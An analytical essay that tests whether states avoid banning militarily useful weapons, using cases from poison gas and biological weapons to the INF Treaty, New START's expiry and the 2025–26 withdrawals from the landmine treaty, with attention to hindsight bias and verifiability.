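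A ban can also make a weapon less useful in fact. Historians often cite lack of preparation as one reason armies did not use gas in the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald add that legal and moral opposition had helped stop armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. If so, gas was less useful in 1940 partly because of the 1925 ban. A researcher who rated gas using even the most honest military papers of 1940 would still mistake an effect of the ban for its cause, so the rating has to rest on evidence from before the restraint began.

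### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons soon after its own tests suggested that they could work. In the 1960s its armed forces released biological agents over the Pacific in large trials, and the results indicated that a single aircraft could spread disease over a very wide area. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. American officials had also concluded that the weapons were of limited tactical use.

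These judgements are compatible. A biological weapon can infect a huge area and still be of little help to a commander who needs to take a hill within hours, because its victims fall ill days later. The United States also had nuclear weapons for attacks on that scale, so biological weapons may have added little.

But a researcher who knows about the ban can easily quote the officials and leave out the trials. If the United States had kept the weapons, historians would probably cite the trials as the reason. Nixon called these weapons dangerous and hard to control, which is different from calling them weak. His statement also needs some caution, since a president giving up a weapon has good reason to stress its drawbacks.

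The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but reached a different decision. Scharre and Lamberth report that it was building a second generation of biological weapons even as it joined the 1972 treaty that banned them. The programme was massive and secret, and continued into the 1990s. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth a great deal of money and the risk of exposure. The American renunciation may have raised the weapons' value, since a secret arsenal gives a bigger advantage when the rival has none. Or Soviet leaders may have assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

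A table that lists biological weapons as "low utility, ban successful" would be right about the United States but wrong about the Soviet Union, which saw military value in them and broke the ban. A historian writing in 1980 could not have known the scale of the Soviet programme, and might have cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of both superpowers abandoning a weapon neither wanted.

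### Explosive bullets

The Russian army developed an explosive bullet in 1863 to blow up ammunition stores. It went off only when it hit something hard. An 1867 version also exploded in soft targets, including people. The next year Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to ban explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Their declaration condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men".

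The word "uselessly" describes the extra suffering, so it isn't a contemporary rating of the bullet's military utility. An explosive bullet disables a soldier, but the objection was that an ordinary bullet does so too, with a less terrible wound. The new bullet therefore had little utility against people compared with an ordinary one. It had more against an ammunition wagon, because an ordinary bullet might pass through without setting anything off.

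The declaration is also weak evidence of what governments thought before the talks. They wrote it while agreeing to the ban, when it suited them to call the weapon they were giving up needless. Russia may have proposed the ban because its army saw little value in the bullet, or because Russia feared that every other army would soon have it. Russian military papers from 1863 to 1867 would be better evidence.

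Later events make the explosive bullet's military utility even harder to judge. Royse, who knew that explosive bullets had proved effective against aircraft, treated them as a useful weapon whose ban had failed. Scharre and Lamberth point out that armies have rarely used bullets meant to explode inside the body, and other historians might conclude from this that states had kept a ban on a useless weapon. Both accounts fit the utility law, but they concern different uses of the bullet.

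### Ratings that do not depend on hindsight

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that some weapons were obviously useful before anyone knew whether states would ban them. Stalin ordered the building of an atomic bomb, and navies argued for keeping submarines, before the attempts to ban those weapons had failed.

This is a good answer, and it limits how much hindsight can explain. The invented example assumed that the clear cases split evenly. If the clear cases in the actual record favour the law, biased ratings have only exaggerated a real pattern. Anyone defending the law would have a stronger argument if they left out gas and explosive bullets and relied on the clear cases.

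Few weapons had their military utility judged before the outcome was known, and most of those are high-utility weapons. Gas, biological weapons and explosive bullets are at the low end of the scale, but each had some army or government that wanted it. A test needs both high- and low-utility weapons, and it is harder to find weapons that everyone agreed were useless before states banned them.

Even for nuclear weapons, the rating of military utility depends on the purpose. Their value as a deterrent is hard to dispute, but their value in battle is less clear. Price and Tannenwald point out that the United States did not use them in the crises of the late 1940s and early 1950s, when it had a virtual monopoly, and effectively ruled them out against Iraq in 1991. They argue that moral concerns helped persuade American leaders that nuclear weapons had little military use. If that is right, some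 later statements that the weapons were useless in battle resulted partly from the restraint. This does not weaken the case that states keep nuclear weapons because they value them as a deterrent, but a researcher studying limits on use could not rely on a rating based on deterrence.

### What a sound rating would need

A sound rating of a weapon's military utility would begin with documents written before the talks, and before any earlier ban that might have affected what armies bought and trained for. Internal papers are usually better evidence than speeches, because a government may praise or belittle a weapon in public to improve its bargaining position. The documents should come from sceptics as well as enthusiasts, so a gas warfare department's opinion of gas should be compared with the infantry's.

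These documents may turn out to be wrong about the weapon, as many forecasts of military technology have been. But governments decide whether to accept a ban based on what they believe at the time, so those beliefs are the right thing to measure when explaining the decision, even if they were mistaken. Explaining whether the ban later held requires a new rating of the weapon's military utility for each later date.

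Each rating should also name a state, a task and the best available substitute, because a rating such as "gas, high utility" is too vague to check. A historian can research and dispute a rating of gas's utility to Britain in 1940 against German-held ports, compared with explosive bombs.

Finally, raters should not know the outcome. A researcher could remove the names and dates from a file and ask two people to rate it independently, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer. Their disagreements would show which cases were ambiguous before anyone looked at the outcomes. This will fail for famous weapons, since a rater will recognise chlorine at Ypres even without names or dates. It could work for less familiar ones if the file contains nothing written after the outcome was known. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, so a rater who read a modern summary might pick up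 the outcome from what it emphasises.

Fischhoff's design could also measure the bias directly. A researcher could give the same file to three groups of raters, tell one that the ban held, tell another that it collapsed, and tell the third nothing. If the first group rated the weapon as less useful than the second, the difference would show how far knowledge of the outcome shifts such ratings.

Such a project would be slow, and the archives would limit it. American and British military papers from the early twentieth century are easy to consult, while many Soviet and Chinese ones remain closed. Governments also write less about weapons they don't argue over, so the files would be thinnest for the weapons that nobody tried to ban.

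## Could something that goes with utility explain the pattern?

If useful weapons also tend to be easy to hide, states may ban few of them for that reason and not because they are useful. This is confounding, in which a third factor tends to accompany the supposed cause and itself produces the outcome. The main candidate in arms control is verifiability, or how safely states can check on one another.

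Useful weapons are often hard to check on. A missile on a truck is worth more to an army than the same missile in a silo, because the enemy cannot easily find and destroy it. For the same reason, it is hard to count by satellite. But some useful weapons are also hard to hide. In 1921 battleships were among the most valuable weapons a country could own, and countries could not hide them in shipyards.

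An invented example shows how large the error can be. States make 40 attempts to ban a weapon, half of them aimed at militarily useful weapons. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time if compliance is easy to check and 20% if it is hard, whatever the weapon's utility.

| | Low utility | High utility |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 12 of 15 succeed | 4 of 5 succeed |
| Hard to check | 1 of 5 succeeds | 3 of 15 succeed |
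| All attempts | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Among weapons equally easy to check on, utility makes no difference to the chance of a ban. A researcher who did not record verifiability would see only the bottom row, and might conclude that high utility lowers that chance by 30 percentage points.

### A model of inspection and cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though both would save money by settling for the balance of power that an arms race would produce. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that states also avoid agreements because inspectors would see other things, such as where their forces are weak.

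Their model has two states. State B might build a weapon, and state A wants to stop it. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either takes costly action, such as an invasion or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses in secret whether to invest in the weapon, at a cost *k*. The investment works with probability *λ*. If it does, A finds out at once and must offer B better terms from then on.
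4. If the investment fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors.

Without a deal, B invests whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. A then puts up with it or fights to prevent it, and both outcomes waste resources. In a deal, B stays unarmed and A pays it with better terms, out of what the two of them save. In slightly simplified form, B keeps its word if

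*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here *S* is the total saving from the deal, *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, *V* is what B could expect if the deal collapsed before then, and *δ* is how much a state values the next round compared with this one. The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

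A more useful weapon raises *W*. This increases the gain from arming, *W* − *V*, so A needs a better chance of catching B. Utility therefore still matters alongside verifiability in this account, because whether a deal holds depends on how good detection is relative to that gain.

Better detection usually means more inspection, which brings in a second condition. If *M* is what A could expect from a conflict after learning what its inspectors saw, the deal is safe only if

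1 + *δM* + [*δλW* + *δ*(1 − *λ*)*V* − *k*] ≤ 1 / (1 − *δ*).

The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in future. The left side is the sum of the value of the current round, what A could gain by exploiting the inspections, and what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left side is larger, no division of what is in dispute will keep both states in the deal. *W* appears in this inequality too, so the inspections can safely reveal less when the weapon is more useful.

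An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10, *δ* is 0.9, and *k* and *λ* are both 0.1. Without the weapon, B expects 3 from a conflict and A expects 5.

| B's value from conflict with the weapon | Chance of detection a deal needs | Highest safe value of conflict to A after inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 9 | 77% | 5.8 |

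The middle column assumes that inspections reveal nothing else of military value. If they catch 30% of attempts to cheat, only the least useful weapon can be controlled, but at 80% all three can. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that when inspections give away no secrets, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting the weapon is. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so neither side takes a military risk by signing.

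In this model, a weapon's usefulness prevents a deal only when inspections are too weak or too revealing. The proof assumes that each government knows what the other would gain from arming, but real governments often have to guess.

### Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The settings are important, but there are only three, and Coe and Vaynman both chose them and judged how risky inspection was in each.

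After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and inspectors learned of other hidden work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence could not determine from outside Iraq whether Saddam had given up the weapons.

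Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at the palaces and the security office. The United States took this as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

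This is good evidence that fear of inspection can wreck a deal, since Iraq suffered badly for appearing to hide weapons it no longer had. But it does little to show whether verifiability or utility explains the pattern, because both governments thought such weapons would transform the balance of power, so the temptation to cheat was high too. Inspection was also dangerous largely because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the same inspections would have been much safer for a government that nobody was trying to overthrow.

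### Battleships, bombers and submarines

The great powers' talks between the world wars make a better comparison, because the same governments discussed several weapons at once. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships and other large warships, while talks on armies and air forces produced nothing. Battleships were hardly less valuable than bombers at the time, but they took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The treaty had no inspections. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary", and each navy relied on its own intelligence.

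A civilian aircraft factory, by contrast, could switch to bombers quickly, and a country with conscription could expand its army in weeks. Inspections could have helped, as Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown. But Britain refused them because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting British promises of protection. The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

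The naval limits reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade. They expired at the end of 1936, after Japan, under a more militarist government, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Japan left openly, so its departure was not a failure of detection.

The submarine is harder to explain. In 1921 a British official wrote that the Admiralty would soon hear of the construction of "a battleship or a submarine", which suggests that both were easy to detect. Yet the Washington conference limited battleships and could not agree on limits for submarines. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe's study of technologies with both civilian and military uses, reports that the naval treaties did later restrict the design and size of submarines, again without inspections. How easily a navy could spot a new submarine is unlikely to explain why states agreed on these limits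 in 1930 but not in 1922.

France and Japan said in 1921 that they needed submarines because they were weaker at sea or wanted a cheap defence. Their reasons fit the utility law better than they fit an explanation based only on verifiability. Cost may also be part of the explanation. Battleships were so expensive that limiting them saved a great deal of money (a large *S* in the model), much more than limiting submarines.

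### Missiles and missile defences

American and Soviet officials understood the problem early. The CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also expose more American secrets. For most of the Cold War, the Soviets refused the inspections the Americans demanded.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, with inspectors to verify it, and the talks failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspections. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that spy satellites made the 1972 agreement possible. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

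Vaynman and Volpe prefer the explanation that Soviet missiles became easier to identify, and that better cameras mattered less. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar boosters and the same facilities, so American analysts could not tell the two programmes apart. By 1971 the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The appendix also mentions a third possibility, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was less of an obstacle once it had caught up.

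The limits in SALT I were due to last five years, but both sides kept to them for longer while they negotiated a successor. SALT II followed in 1979. The United States never ratified it but largely observed its limits until 1986. Later treaties made deeper cuts.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, restricted defences against long-range missiles to two sites on each side, and later to one. Such defences needed large radars and fixed launch sites, and the two countries checked on each other with satellites and other intelligence. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew openly in 2002 to build defences the treaty forbade.

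The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best test of the inspection argument, because satellites could not verify compliance. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections at missile facilities. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either.

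When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators found a narrower method of verification. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much like it. The Americans devised a sensor that could tell which type was leaving the factory without revealing the SS-25's technical details. The missiles were as useful as before, but the two countries signed the treaty now that they had a safer way to check compliance.

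Coe and Vaynman also say that Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous because they decided that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. This is weaker evidence than the sensor. Leaders who already wanted a treaty had a motive to play down the risks, and historians may rate those risks as mild because they know the leaders signed. Ratings of verifiability, like ratings of utility, can therefore depend on whether a treaty was signed.

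Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule, and each side went back to relying on its own intelligence. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia also halted the required data exchanges that year, though both countries said they still observed the numerical limits.

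If they did, a cap on highly valued weapons survived for three years with almost no formal verification. Satellites may have been enough to deter a large violation, or neither country may have wanted more warheads than the treaty allowed.

Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", and wanted a new one that included China. In August, half a year after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control, with Washington unwilling to hold talks in the current conditions.

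Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that these were the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty lapsed. The leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but reached no concrete agreement on weapons. Business Standard's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first ever trilateral talks amid global tensions* explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

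Trump told the meeting, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." That is close to the utility law, but he was talking about giving the weapons up, and New START had only capped them. The main obstacle to a new cap was the question of which countries it should cover. Russia, for its part, wanted to include Britain and France.

### Caps and bans

A defender of the utility law can reply that the law is about bans, and that most of these treaties only capped a weapon. The same reply applies to the nuclear agreements in Scharre and Lamberth's table.

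The reply works for the strict version, which holds that states never ban a highly useful weapon. The INF Treaty is a difficult case for this version, because it eliminated a whole class of missile. Defenders can answer that both countries had other missiles able to hit many of the same targets. That is only partly convincing, because the American Pershing 2 could reach Moscow from Europe much sooner than a missile fired from the United States, and the Soviet leadership feared it for that reason. Their stronger point is that the ban ended after 32 years, so the treaty is not a case of states giving up a useful weapon for good.

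The reply gives less support to the other versions. Caps don't affect the statistical version, because they add no bans to the record. They don't establish the causal version either. If states only cap their most useful weapons, the reason may be that a ban on them is harder to verify.

Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that. They point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A state that secretly builds ten bombs gains little if its rival has 100, but may gain a decisive advantage if its rival has none. Usefulness and verifiability both contribute, because the more a state could gain by cheating, the better the monitoring must be. A defender of the claim can fairly cite this as support for the causal version. It also means that better verification could turn some caps into bans without making the weapons less useful.

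The reply makes it harder to argue from the utility law that restraint is hopeless, because states have repeatedly capped weapons they considered vital.

### Weapons with civilian look-alikes

Vaynman and Volpe list 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and divide some by period, which gives 29 episodes. They rate each episode on two traits. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A widely used technology is risky to inspect. For example, an inspector who visits a factory to check on one kind of drone may learn about many others.

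Counting the episodes in which Vaynman and Volpe record some agreement gives this:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide use | 16 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

All 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology led to some agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 others. The only agreement in the bottom right cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The widely used and easily distinguished group includes artillery, combat aircraft and machine guns, which armies value highly.

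However, an agreement counts even if it restricts only some uses of a technology, and in three of the 16 cases the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. The table does not record whether the agreements worked. It also has no column for military utility, so it cannot show whether distinguishability matters more than utility.

Integration is only a rough guide to utility because it measures how many uses a technology has rather than how much it helps with any one of them. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as narrow despite its enormous power. They use this narrowness to explain why states that promised not to build nuclear weapons let inspectors into their power plants. An inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger.

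In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. A 1984 report to Congress said that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems. Both superpowers thought they might gain from a ban, so the usefulness of the weapons cannot fully explain why three rounds of talks failed.

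### Rivals of utility and routes for it

The number of states that have to agree might also explain part of the pattern. The Washington treaty needed agreement among five naval powers, and the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 needed only two governments. Talks on general disarmament between the wars involved many more, and a dispute over including China held up a successor to New START. Verification also gets harder with more members, since each may fear inspectors from several rivals.

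Another possible factor is whether negotiators can find a clear dividing line. SALT I counted silos because a silo is hard to mistake for anything else. The INF Treaty set its limit at zero, so a single sighting of a banned missile would prove a violation. A clear line depends partly on the technology and partly on the negotiators' skill, and it can exist even for a very useful weapon.

Unlike the other factors, the availability of substitutes is part of the definition of utility used here. Counting it as a separate explanation would attribute some of utility's effect to something else.

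The same mistake is possible with verifiability. Suppose that, in the invented table of 40 attempts, armies hid the useful weapons because they were useful, and this made them hard to check on. Usefulness would then cause the 30-point drop in the chance of a ban, and comparing only weapons that were equally easy to check on would wrongly remove that effect. If the weapons were instead hard to check on because they were small, the comparison would be right and usefulness would have no effect. The figures in the table are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out what made the weapons hard to check on.

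One practical test is whether the factor would have changed if the weapon had become more useful and nothing else had happened. A microbe would be just as small and a closed society just as secretive, so size and secrecy compete with utility as explanations. But utility can act through the number of states involved, because more governments want a weapon once it has proved useful.

The growing usefulness of drones may have made them harder to control by making them harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft until 2006 and hard afterwards. As drones became cheaper and more capable, armies and companies found more uses for them, and military and civilian models came to look alike. Battleships, by contrast, were easy to count because the heavy guns and thick armour that made them powerful needed an enormous hull.

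## What happens to a restraint when a weapon comes to seem more useful?

Comparing battleships with submarines can hardly isolate the effect of usefulness, because the two differ in so many other ways. Following one weapon over time partly solves this problem. An anti-personnel mine wounds people in much the same way as it did in 1997, the treaty defines it in the same words, and it is about as easy to hide in a warehouse. If governments come to see mines as more useful and then abandon the ban, the reason is unlikely to be how horrific mines are, how the treaty defines them or how hard the ban is to verify.

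A simple equation shows what the comparison gains. Suppose a government's commitment to a ban is

*K* = *f* − *bu* − *ct*,

where *f* stands for the weapon's fixed traits, *u* for its utility to that government, and *t* for anything else that can grow and weaken the ban, such as a threat from a neighbour. The weights *b* and *c* say how much *u* and *t* matter. Between two dates, *K* changes by −*b*Δ*u* − *c*Δ*t*, where Δ means "change in". The fixed traits cancel out, even if nobody can measure them. But a researcher can put the whole change down to utility only if *t* stayed the same.

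### Bombing from the air

In 1899 the first Hague conference forbade armies to drop projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Balloon crews could not aim, but the delegates expected more accurate, steerable airships soon and planned to reconsider the ban once the weapon improved.

By the second conference, in 1907, aircraft had improved, and the ban was up for renewal. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing it. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, thought they did so mainly because each had made progress in aeronautics. States did not generally ratify the renewal, and settled for extending to aircraft a rule against bombarding undefended towns.

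Britain moved in the opposite direction. It refused to ratify the 1899 ban, and that year Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, urged experiments with bombing from balloons because, he argued, better weapons could make up for small numbers. By 1907 Britain feared that aircraft would threaten its command of the sea, and it supported renewing the ban. As aircraft came to seem more useful, some governments became less willing to accept a ban and Britain became more willing, but a ban needed all of them to agree.

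An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The 1923 rules that Royse discusses in connection with explosive bullets would also have outlawed bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but the powers never adopted them. At the League of Nations disarmament conference in 1932, the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. The conference rejected the plan, partly because some delegates thought civil aircraft would undermine it.

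When the Second World War began, governments pledged not to aim at civilians from the air, but within a few years they were destroying whole cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to the difficulty of complying. Bombers could not reliably hit a factory without hitting the houses around it, so an air force that wanted to bomb factories could not keep the pledge.

The years from 1899 to 1907 are the best evidence here for the causal version of the utility law. The period was short, the governments were largely the same, and they took their positions before anyone had bombed from an aeroplane, so hindsight about the world wars cannot have shaped those positions. But the objection to balloons was that nobody could aim from them, so a more accurate airship would be less objectionable as well as more useful. Either change could explain why the ban lost support. The ban also expired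 on the date its drafters had set, which is a milder failure than states violating it while it was in force.

After 1907 the comparison is much weaker, because governments were no longer considering the same restraint. The 1899 rule banned a method of attack, the 1907 and 1923 rules protected certain targets, and the 1932 plan would have abolished a type of aircraft. In 1977, when aircraft were far more useful than in 1907, governments did agree on rules for attacking land targets from the air. More accurate weapons may have helped by making the rules easier to obey.

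### What armies thought of mines before the ban

Governments and campaigners argued about how useful anti-personnel mines were before the 1997 treaty banned them, so some assessments predate the ban. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a January 1994 meeting at which national military experts agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. At treaty talks in 1995 and early 1996, most states did not want to give up mines, usually because their defence ministries considered them highly effective.

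The study reached the opposite conclusion. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a former British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on clearing mines. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Infantry had sometimes walked through minefields and accepted the losses. The study estimated that a person crossing a minefield with three mines per metre of front had about a 10% chance of stepping on one. By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed its conclusions.

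The ICRC had called for a total ban in February 1994, before it commissioned the study, so it had a stake in the answer. It also set a severe test, because few weapons decide a war on their own, and a minefield that delays an attack by an hour may still be worth laying. But according to the study, the governments that praised mines seldom offered evidence either.

In December 1997, less than two years after the defence ministries had resisted a ban on mines, 122 governments signed one. Mines had hardly changed since. Some governments may have come to see mines as less useful, and others may have been willing to give up a weapon they still valued. Some of the states that had resisted did not sign. To the extent that governments signed without changing their minds about mines, something other than a fall in usefulness produced the ban.

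A panel of senior military experts reaffirmed the study's findings in December 2004, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), a blog post by its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, and a colleague.

### Did the war in Ukraine make mines more useful?

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has laid mines there on a huge scale. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute, that the war has shown mines to be useful. Their main evidence is the Surovikin Line, a belt of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields more than 800 kilometres long that Russia built before Ukraine's offensive of summer 2023. It slowed the Ukrainians and forced them into static fighting that suited Russia. Mines also channel attackers into areas that artillery and drones already cover.

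But the brief discusses mines in general, and the treaty bans only anti-personnel ones. The Surovikin Line contained both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, along with much else, so its success does not show how much the anti-personnel mines contributed. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who complains that when Poland was deciding whether to leave the treaty, nobody presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops.

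Tollefsen and Evans (2025), who both work for the ICRC, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that these mines have become less useful. They say that armies can now use drones and other sensors to watch ground they once had to mine, that precision weapons can close a route and reopen it, and that better equipment clears minefields faster. They cite Russian and Norwegian military analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which contain no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines brought a measurable advantage. They admit that such reports rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from other mines, so the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody assessed their effect separately.

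Their argument about cost is weaker. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, with a commercial surveillance system at about $2,000, but the 1996 study put the price of a simple mine at about $3. The technology has also changed, though they suggest it has not. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Ukraine has been 3D-printing mines and dropping them from drones.

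It is therefore unsettled whether mines have become more useful. In explaining why governments left the treaty, what they believed about the usefulness of mines matters more than whether they were right.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) quotes their statement, which says that the security situation in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April. The exits followed the treaty's six-month notice period:

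| | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice | 27 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Left | 27 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments explained their withdrawals somewhat differently. Estonia's official notice, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cites the "deteriorated security situation". Its foreign minister, Margus Tsakhkna, went further, saying the war had taught Estonia not to accept weapons limits that its adversary ignores, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Lithuania's foreign minister called Russia the greatest long-term threat to Europe, as prm.ua's *Baltic countries notify UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* reports. Latvia gave its reasons in the joint statement. Finland's prime minister said his country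 faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changed environment. Poland argued that leaving would help it defend itself, and pointed to Ukraine's experience. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, wanted to be able to mine the border within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war stays bound until the conflict ends. On 18 July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty for the rest of the war, and the UN circulated its notice on 21 July. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the current circumstances when Ukraine joined. In Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026), Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian lawmaker, says his country cannot remain bound when its enemy has no restrictions. Delval and Rogers find the ministry's legal argument hard to sustain,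 since the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend.

Lithuania had already withdrawn from the cluster munitions treaty, a step it took in September 2024 and that took effect in March 2025. Droege and her colleague call the withdrawal unprecedented. Lithuania was the only one of the five that could leave, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined, so its exit may be less of an exception than it looks.

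By late November 2026 the mine treaty had 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ukraine was producing, acquiring and using mines, and Poland appeared to be producing or developing them. The National reports that Poland wants almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028.

### Who left and who stayed

The treaty had 166 members before the exits, so the five that left were 3% of them. That figure makes the withdrawals look trivial, but most members are far from Russia and had no comparable reason to leave. Narrower groups give a different picture:

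| Group | Members before the exits | Left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 166 | 5 | 3% |
| Members bordering Russia or Ukraine, apart from Ukraine and Russia's ally Belarus | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| NATO members bordering Russia | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The five that stayed in the second group are Norway, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Moldova. Only Norway borders Russia, and it was among the 22 members that publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals.

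If five members had left at random, the chance that all five would come from the six in the last row is about 1 in 165 million. But four of the five recommended leaving in a single statement, and Finland followed within two weeks. If the exits were one decision, the chance that it would come from that group is 6 in 166, or about 1 in 28. Either way, bordering Russia plainly mattered, but the count cannot show whether it mattered because it made mines more useful or for some other reason.

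Norway also borders Russia and kept the ban, but it is an imperfect comparison because it probably has less use for mines. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is about 1,300. Norway may also consider mines less effective, since the analysis that Tollefsen and Evans cite came from its own defence research institute. Its decision to stay could therefore fit the utility law, but one country is too few to tell.

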